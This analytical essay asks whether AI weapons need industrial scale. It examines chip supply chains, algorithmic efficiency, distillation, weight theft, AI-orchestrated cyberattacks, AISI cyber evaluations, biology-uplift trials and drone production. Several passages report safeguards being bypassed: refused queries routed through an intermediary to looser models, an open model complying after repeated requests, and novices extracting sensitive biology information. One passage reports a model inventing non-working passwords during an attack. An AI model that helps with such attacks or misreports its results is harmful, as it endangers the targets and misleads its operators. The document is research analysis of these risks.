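Even very rich companies are finding advanced AI hard to pay for. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter, and that Google's parent plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares.

A newcomer needs more than money to enter this competition, because the chips depend on very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones. TSMC relies on lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and three companies make almost all of it. By the end of 2025,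 five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power.

China's experience shows how hard it is to build a second supply chain. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei's tightest constraint is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap in output. That may well be right about the next few years, but General Groves was just as confident in 1945 that the Soviet Union would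 need many years to build an atomic bomb, and he was wrong.

The gap also matters less than the ratio makes it seem. At the useful speed assumed above, Horinger could repeat the Grok 4 run in about six months. China can also get foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving, a discrepancy consistent with large-scale smuggling.

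Being the first to train a frontier model therefore requires industrial scale by any sensible definition, and the scale needed is rising. It already takes more money and electricity than the bomb programme did. It needs far fewer specialists (Niall Ferguson counts the elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds), though building the data centres takes many more electricians and other skilled workers. The data centres can also be built quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a frontier data centre that took about four months to build.

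### Reproducing the same abilities later

Researchers keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by improving model designs, training data and the use of chips. Estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to more than sixteenfold a year. They vary partly because the gain depends on which ability is measured, and partly because nobody can cleanly separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data. The gains compound, so the low and high estimates imply vastly different totals after several years.

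Suppose a developer with only 1,000 chips wants to match Grok 4 three years after its release. In the table, only the rate of efficiency gains changes, while the chips, their useful speed and the rental prices stay the same.

| Efficiency gain per year | Computing needed after three years | Time on 1,000 chips | Rent for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 40 years | $520 million to $1 billion |
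| 3-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 536 days | $19 million to $39 million |
| 6-fold | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 67 days | $2.4 million to $4.8 million |
| 16-fold | 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 days | $130,000 to $250,000 |

A 536-day training run is near the longest that makes sense. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a developer who waits five months and then starts with better methods will finish about six weeks earlier than one who starts immediately. Epoch AI has modelled this kind of trade-off to estimate how long a training run is worth continuing.

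If cost and power scale with computing as they do at New Carlisle, 1,000 chips would need about $50 million of plant and 1.6 megawatts of power. Epoch generally tracks sites that will draw roughly 100 megawatts or more, and says that smaller ones are harder to find. A cluster of 1,000 chips would be easy to overlook among the world's ordinary server rooms.

The example rests on assumed rates, but data from released models support it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. Grok 4 scores 147.4, and Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released six months later, scores 148.2. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about one eighty-sixth as much as training Grok 4. A thousand chips could complete Kimi K2.5's training in 168 days.

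An 86-fold gain in half a year exceeds even the highest estimates of algorithmic progress, so other factors must have contributed. xAI seems to have used its computing rather wastefully, since OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher on less than a seventh of the computing. Epoch marks its figures for both American models as speculative. Moonshot may also have tuned its model for the kinds of test that Epoch counts, and it may have used an American model to help develop it.

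That help would have come through distillation. The student model's training figures leave out the cost of the teacher model, so distillation can look like a large gain in efficiency. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that the method gives competitors powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in this account, but it isn't the only source. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows that distillation has spread from universities into ordinary industrial use, with Beijing's encouragement. Chinese officials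 defend distillation as a standard technique, which it is, since American companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

The same review found that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do and does not remove the need for advanced chips. A model's owner can also make distillation harder. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that new defences cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. The article also cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Nobody has published technical evidence for that accusation, but if it is true, Anthropic's defences mostly shifted the distillation to OpenAI.

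If followers also learn from the leader where to put their effort, as Arbel and Tokson argue, final training runs should take a larger share of a follower's research computing than of a leader's. Denain and Wu checked this against the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, against OpenAI's 9.6%, as the theory predicts. But Z.ai's was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu rightly say that three companies are too few to settle the question.

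The companies' totals may be more useful than their ratios. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and Z.ai spent $216 million, and both produced models not far behind the leaders. Those sums are a realistic price for reproducing frontier abilities within a year. They are far more than the rent for one final training run and far less than OpenAI's $5 billion. A terrorist group could not pay that much, let alone hire the engineers. Dozens of governments and a great many companies could, so reproduction takes the resources of a substantial business but falls short of industrial scale as defined here. If efficiency gains are closer to sixteenfold than threefold a year, much smaller groups will soon be able to afford to match any particular model.

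Nuclear technology has never become cheaper nearly this fast. Finke notes that because AI is getting cheaper so quickly, a treaty limit on training compute would not stop progress below that limit.

### Copying the weights

Someone who can get a finished model's file doesn't have to train the model. The file's size depends on how many weights, or parameters, the model has and how precisely each one is recorded. Developers usually train with 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. They can then round each weight to one byte or even half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. A model with one trillion parameters, about the size of Moonshot's Kimi models, takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, one terabyte at one byte and half a terabyte at half a byte.

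A pocket-sized drive can hold any of these. A one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, which many households can buy.

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still needed four years and an enormous industry to build one bomb from it. A spy who stole a model's weights, by contrast, would have the finished product, and the buyer could have it running on rented chips the next day. The owner would still have the original, so they might not notice the theft.

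Companies with closed models guard their weights closely for this reason, and a state intelligence service is a more plausible thief than a criminal gang. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so copying one requires no theft. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

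Both figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on. It finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make the lag closer to eight months. The lag also varies by subject, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber skills. By all of these estimates, a rough equivalent of the best model is free to download within about eight months.

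Copying therefore needs no industry, and it has no counterpart in a nuclear programme. But somebody has to train the model and choose to publish it, and a company that publishes its models can stop. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models but offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own servers. If the handful of companies that publish near-frontier models stopped, everyone who relies on downloads would have to keep using the last version they had. Governments that want to slow the spread of AI have more hope of influencing those few companies than millions of downloaders.

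### Running the model

A model can answer questions at a useful speed only if its weights are held in the memory of the chips that run it. Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, holds 141 gigabytes. A standard server contains eight H200s, with a combined memory of 1.128 terabytes (longform.social).

| Bytes per weight | File size for one trillion parameters | H200 chips needed to hold it |
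|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 terabytes | 15 |
| 1 | 1 terabyte | 8 |
| ½ | 0.5 terabytes | 4 |

So a single server can hold the model at one byte per weight, with about 128 gigabytes left for the text the model is processing. Such a server costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Renting eight slightly older chips would cost $12 to $24 an hour at the prices Denain and Wu assume, and H200s cost somewhat more. Small businesses and most criminal gangs could afford that.

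The leading closed models are probably larger. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, also on LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos might have ten trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would need 71 H200s, or nine servers. Even if it is twice that size, a stolen copy would fit in a few racks.

Renting chips from a cloud company creates records, and the company can refuse a customer or notice what a customer is doing. Buying the chips avoids this, and eight chips are much easier to smuggle than eight thousand.

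Using a model to do a great deal of work at once takes much more hardware. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and each step takes computing. The number of agents one server can run at once varies a lot with the model and the task. If it is 50, then 100,000 agents need 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips, which at New Carlisle's ratios would cost about $800 million and draw 25 megawatts. A government trying to automate its cyber operations or weapons research would want at least that many agents, so it would need something like a proper data centre.

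This cost is falling too. Epoch estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. The range is too wide to forecast a particular case, but within a year even the low end would cut the cost of an $800 million operation to under $100 million.

Running one capable model therefore takes about as much equipment as a small office has, while running a very large number of them still takes industrial-scale facilities. Nuclear weapons differ in that one bomb can destroy a city, but its owner cannot quickly copy it or use it again.

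### What is a late copy worth?

People who think industrial scale still protects us can accept all these figures and reply that the frontier moves on. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will be 125 times bigger in three years. The leaders will use the better algorithms too, so if efficiency also triples each year, their models will be trained with about 3,400 times as much effective compute as Grok 4. The developer with 1,000 chips that has just matched Grok 4 will then be further behind the leaders than when it started.

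This is a good argument about rivalry between great powers. An army or an intelligence service wants a better model than its opponent has, so a three-year-old model may be nearly worthless to it. The argument is much weaker where the harm depends on reaching a fixed level of ability. Someone who wants to break into a company's computers only needs a model good enough to get past that company's defences, whether or not better models exist.

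But the defences may have improved in the meantime, which was the purpose of Anthropic's limited early release of Mythos. If defenders always get the best model first, an attacker with an older one may search for holes they have already fixed. Their advantage could even grow, since they can also afford to run far more copies.

Whether this works depends on how long the head start is and what people do with it. A large software company can fix a flaw and send out the repair within days, so a lead of four to eight months is plenty. Many hospitals, water companies and small firms take far longer to install updates, and some run equipment whose makers no longer issue any. An old model may stay dangerous to them for years after more capable models have appeared.

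## Can small groups use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons?

The claim that some AI-enabled weapons don't require industrial scale is strongest for cyberattacks and biological weapons. A criminal gang can afford a server that runs a capable open-weight model, and a terrorist can buy a subscription to a better one. But an attacker also needs practical skill, materials, people who can work together in secret, and a way to deliver the attack. AI provides much more of what an attacker needs for a cyberattack than for a biological weapon.

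| What a group needs | For a cyberattack | For a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | AI finds flaws in software and explains them | AI explains much of the science |
| Practical skill | AI can do most of the work itself | AI can advise, but a person has to do the laboratory work |
| Materials | A computer and a connection | Organisms, equipment and a laboratory, none of which AI supplies |
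| Organisation | AI agents can replace much of a team | AI can replace some advisers, but the group must still stay together and stay hidden |
| Delivery | The internet | A physical release that works, on which AI can only advise |

### An attack carried out mostly by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as which data to steal. In one example, the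 model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

The model also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards these errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This case is weaker evidence about small groups than it might seem, because by Anthropic's account the attackers were well-resourced professionals working for a state. They didn't need their own data centre, but they ran the model on Anthropic's servers, so the company could see what they were doing, ban their accounts and warn the victims. Anthropic's report also leaves out the technical evidence outsiders would need to check who was responsible or how much of the work the AI did.

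Better evidence about small groups came ten months later. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that criminals and lone individuals had begun to work in much the same way. Some of the criminals were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a network that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and extracted the data of about 200 of its customers. It also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two other cases from the same report. A lone activist used stolen access keys to Anthropic's models to attack European political parties. Two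 undergraduates at a Chinese university ran an automated search that in one month produced more than a dozen possible "zero-days", which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

Anthropic believes that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible, but nobody has measured what the same people could have done without AI. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and the flaws the students found were only "possible" ones. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were the most notable it had found, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

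Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that technical skill no longer separates the dangerous users from the rest. Orchestration, or how well a person directs several AI agents at once, matters more. AI seems to have replaced much of the hacking team, but someone still has to manage the agents and decide what to do with the stolen data.

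### What the British tests found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the first version of Mythos became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises that no model could do before April 2025.

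Within weeks, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, according to an AISI finding quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. That rise could be luck, since two equally good models would produce an improvement that large nearly one time in five. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates a network that controls industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before.

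In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI's cyberattack abilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though AISI could not tell whether they had started a new trend or were a one-time jump.

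The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones because they have no active defenders, they lack common security tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but does not claim that it could succeed against well-defended ones.

A 30% success rate is still serious, because criminals can choose their victims. A gang that will take money from anyone can try ten companies, and if each is as easy to break into as the simulation, the chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The same rate would be very poor for a spy who must get into one particular ministry without being noticed.

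### When will criminals have models this good?

A gang that runs an open-weight model avoids the company monitoring that could get it banned from Claude. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

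The estimate combines two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation, it stalled at around step 11, only as far as a model nearly seven months older had reached. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and further behind in the simulation. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because there are many more of them. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

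Cost is hardly an obstacle. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The open models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but usually complied after a few more requests.

If the same lag applied to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, an open equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this extrapolation because it measured the lag before developers of open models had tried to match Mythos's jump in capability. Niall Ferguson reports that Anthropic estimated others would catch up in six to 18 months, which would be between October 2026 and October 2027 if counted from April.

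The early evidence points to a longer wait. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was significantly below the most recent frontier models. But it was better than GLM-5.2 and helped with offensive tasks without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The extra months are little help to organisations that install security updates late. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, even though Microsoft had released an update for the flaw two months earlier.

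Small groups can already use AI for damaging cyberattacks, and the models they can run privately are improving quickly. It is less clear whether this gives them a weapon comparable to a state's. Criminals were doing serious harm before AI agents existed. In 2021 a ransomware gang caused the largest fuel pipeline in the United States to shut for several days. Most victims of such attacks lose money and time but can restore their systems. To kill large numbers of people through a computer, a group would have to cause physical destruction at several sites at once and defeat the people trying to stop it. No small group has done that, and three completions of Cooling Tower, a simulation with no defenders, don't show that one could.

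### Aum Shinrikyo had money and intent

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, came closer than any other terrorist group to doing what people now fear small groups could do with AI. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, some of them science graduates from good universities, and by some estimates its assets approached $1 billion. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to kill people on a mass scale. The police left the group alone for years, partly because it was a registered religion.

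Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried repeatedly to use botulinum toxin and anthrax as weapons, with no known deaths. In 1993 it released anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used an animal vaccine strain that could not cause the disease. It had more success with chemical weapons. Its attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. Even these attacks fell far short of what Asahara had wanted and what his money might have seemed able to buy.

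Some of Aum's failures came from a lack of knowledge, and a competent adviser might have caught them. Others came from poor laboratory work, crude delivery, and a leader who distrusted his own people and kept changing his mind. AI would have helped much more with the first kind than with the others. It is hard to say how far that help would have taken the cult, because a group that corrects one mistake may fail at the next step.

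The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army scientist who had worked on anthrax for decades, sent them alone. He died before he could be tried, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, one person with skill and access succeeded where a rich cult had failed. An AI model can give anyone some of an expert's knowledge, but not access to an army laboratory.

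### What happened when novices tried the laboratory work

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a model helps people do laboratory work, whereas most studies of AI and biological weapons test what a model knows. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The virus they used was harmless. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

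The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI appeared to make no difference.

The trial can't support a conclusion that firm because so few people in either group succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

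The other results slightly favour AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the later tasks, and 21 of them were reached by a larger share of the AI group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

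In some ways the trial was much easier than a real attempt would be. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, hide their work, or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Even so, only nine of 153 completed the core sequence. In other ways the trial was harder, because participants worked alone, four hours a day, and could not ask anyone for help. A terrorist group could spend longer or recruit a trained biologist.

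A second study from the same month looks quite different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so evidently many novices were using them badly.

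### Was it clumsy hands or bad advice?

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire through practice and can't easily put into words. If that is the barrier, better models might not help much. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer another explanation. They and their colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks from the DNA assembly task, which most people had failed.

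Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had gone into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original figures counted 56 people as having chosen the right ingredients, so the success rate was only 21% and the failures looked like a lack of practical skill. But many of those 56 had ordered several ingredients and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models that the researchers tested no longer made several of the same mistakes.

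This weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation considerably, but 41% is probably too high for novices in general. The people who ended up with a workable plan may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. If everyone who ordered materials had started with the right plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The experiment also tested only one simplified task. Rodriguez and colleagues expect trials with newer models to show more uplift. They may be right, but no one has yet repeated the experiment.

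In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, and that governments shouldn't rely on terrorists being bad at laboratory work. This seems sound as policy advice but is less convincing as a forecast, because Aum Shinrikyo had members with more than basic skills and its biological attacks still failed.

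### Who has been asking AI about pathogens?

The known cases of worrying biological use involve scientists more than terrorists. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five such cases. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* recounts one in which a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked the researcher from using its stronger models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help, mostly in analysing data and designing the study.

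In another case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was linked to a military research institute. The request came through an intermediary that passed refused questions to other companies' models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later returned under new identities. A company can therefore protect its own model and still do little to stop a determined user from getting similar help elsewhere.

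CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company says it cannot assert that these scientists intended harm. Researchers study dangerous traits in viruses to prepare vaccines and recognise the next pandemic, and a chat log from that work can look just like one from a weapons programme. Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic cảnh báo nguy cơ AI bị lợi dụng* reports that a 30-day review by Anthropic found about 35 separate research cases with worrying features. Anthropic rates the overall risk that someone will use AI for biological or chemical weapons as low but not zero.

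There is less evidence about terrorists. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* ("Artificial Intelligence Used in Experiments with Dangerous Viruses"), citing The Guardian, describes an alleged plot in India. Police suspected that a doctor and others had used chatbots and AI search tools to learn about making ricin, a poison. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own initiative.

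These cases fit the view of Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, who told The Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it. According to Digi24, untrained people would most likely try a known agent, while very skilled teams might eventually use AI to design pathogens or toxins that have no treatment. Experts therefore see the more immediate danger in organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. If they are right, AI would first help states with biological weapons, which makes it a problem for rival states as well as for the police.

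### From "a model can help" to "terrorists will succeed"

Sceptics accept that AI spreads knowledge but deny that knowledge was the main obstacle. Brendan Walker-Munro, a security researcher in Australia, distinguishes having a recipe from being able to carry it out. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* ("AI Makes Biological Weapons Easier to Develop"), which relays his comments to Australia's ABC, reports that experts don't think AI yet lets ordinary people make biological weapons easily. The work still takes some professional ability, plus equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. That sum may deter some individuals, but it is far below industrial scale, and Aum could have paid it many thousands of times over. The sceptics' case therefore depends mostly on the skill required.

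An invented example shows how much difference better knowledge might make. Suppose a group must get through five stages, each with its own chance of success.

| Stage | Without AI | AI improves knowledge | AI also improves skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Practical skill | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Materials | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Staying together and hidden | 30% | 30% | 30% |
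| Delivery | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All five | 0.07% | 0.29% | 0.58% |

A model that raised the chance of having the right knowledge from 20% to 80% would quadruple the group's chance of success, but the group would still fail more than 99% of the time. Evidence that a model makes novices four times as accurate on biology questions is therefore not enough to conclude that terrorists with the model will probably succeed.

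People who worry about AI and biology usually reply that a single success could be catastrophic. If 20 groups try in a decade and AI improves only their knowledge, the chance of at least one success rises from about 1.4% to 5.6%. If one success would kill a million people, AI would add about 42,000 expected deaths over the decade, raising the total from roughly 14,000 to 56,000. A government would normally spend a great deal to prevent that, even though the most likely outcome is that every group fails.

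This is a good reply, but it depends on numbers that nobody knows. Very few groups have ever made a serious attempt, so 20 in a decade may be a large overestimate. The chances of success at each stage are also unlikely to be independent, since a group that is competent at one stage is probably competent at others. Anyone who multiplies a small invented probability by a huge number of deaths can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. The calculation should also count what people lose when companies restrict biology questions, including slower work on vaccines.

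The reply also applies mainly to contagious diseases. Ricin and anthrax don't spread from person to person, so an attack with either would be limited to the people it reached directly. A contagious virus could keep spreading after the attacker was dead or in prison, and it would also infect the attacker's own supporters. That should deter groups with political aims and a population to protect, but Aum had an apocalyptic creed and probably would not have cared.

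Cyberattacks are attempted constantly and each one usually does limited damage, so defenders can learn from the attacks that succeed and repair what went wrong. A society can tolerate a fairly high rate of successful break-ins, as ours already does, but it could not rely on engineered epidemics to reveal its weaknesses. The evidence that AI helps small groups is therefore much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, although there is more reason to act on weak evidence when the threat is biological.

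The obstacles to biological weapons may not last, either. Some useful biology models are much smaller than a frontier chatbot, so chip controls aimed at giant data centres would do little to restrict them. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used specialised models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked. The researchers were experts with a good laboratory, so their success is weak evidence of what novices could do. But laboratories are becoming more automated, and some experts cited by Lianhe Zaobao expect this to lower the practical barrier further. A novice who didn't have to do the work by hand would need much less of the skill on which the sceptics' case depends.

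## Do AI-guided drones favour small forces or industrial powers?

An armed drone requires more physical material than a cyberattack, but it doesn't require a laboratory, as a biological weapon does. Anyone can buy the motors, batteries and cameras, but an attacker has to build each drone, fit it with explosives and get it within range. Most attack drones work only once. The attacker can copy the guidance software for free, but every drone needs a full set of parts.

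Charles Ferguson, the investor who argues against limits on AI, bases two claims on this. First, he says the parts of AI weapons are too widespread for anyone to control fully, so he expects many second-tier powers to acquire significant drone forces and terrorists to follow criminals in using AI. Second, he says mass drone warfare favours major powers. He compares its early years to those of the internet, when many small firms gave way to a few giants, and expects military AI models in massive data centres to direct enormous drone forces. He argues that no human staff could manage so many weapons or react in time to an attack by 10,000 drones.

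Leaving aside nuclear weapons, he thinks military power will depend on drone factories, AI and its infrastructure, training data from real battles, and a government's ability to use all three well. He thinks China is the most likely winner, though it lacks battlefield data because it has not fought a war since 1979.

The two claims are compatible, because a group can find parts for 100 drones without being able to replace 10,000 a day. But Ferguson has disclosed investments in Nvidia and six AI venture funds, which give him a financial interest in the claim about major powers. Nvidia would benefit if governments decided they needed vast military data centres.

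Paul Scharre (2026), who writes on military technology, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the recent American war with Iran. He thinks cheap drones and AI are narrowing the gap between the United States and its adversaries, so that smaller states and non-state groups can fight more effectively than their size would suggest. Ferguson answers that Iran and Ukraine did well only because their larger opponents were obsolete or incompetent. He may be right, but this is hard to test because no major power has yet fought with the kind of force he describes.

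### Checking Ferguson's figures

Ferguson puts Ukrainian output at 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, but later in the essay he cites an expected ten million in 2026, or about 27,000 a day. The higher figure comes from President Volodymyr Zelensky, who wants to reach 20 million with foreign support, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. Planned purchases are close to expected output, with about €30 billion allocated to buy 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

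These numbers come from Ukrainian officials, who want to impress Moscow and their donors, but there is little doubt that production has grown. The Australian Army Research Centre says seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year of one type alone, the small "first-person view" (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera.

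Ferguson's figure for China, 8 to 15 million drones this year, is much less reliable. It appears to come from a web page of statistics about DJI, a Chinese company best known for camera drones. The range is too wide to show whether China makes more drones than Ukraine, and it gives little indication of how many are weapons.

Ferguson is roughly right about the American target, but not about its date. He describes a plan to raise production to 300,000 drones by 2027, about one-twentieth of Ukraine's output. The War Zone's *Pentagon Launches $1B Program* reports that the Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme aimed to buy more than 200,000 by 2027 and to pass 300,000 only in early 2028. Buying 300,000 over two years averages 150,000 a year, or 1.5% of the ten million that Zelensky claims. The gap is therefore wider than Ferguson says, although the Pentagon also buys drones through other programmes.

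Even the smaller target has been hard to meet. By 25 August 2026, more than five months after the competition, the winning companies had delivered only 13,440 of the first 22,320 drones. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, blames a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts made outside China, which the companies need because American law bars the military from using Chinese ones. The Pentagon has since chosen suppliers for about 60,000 more drones, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*.

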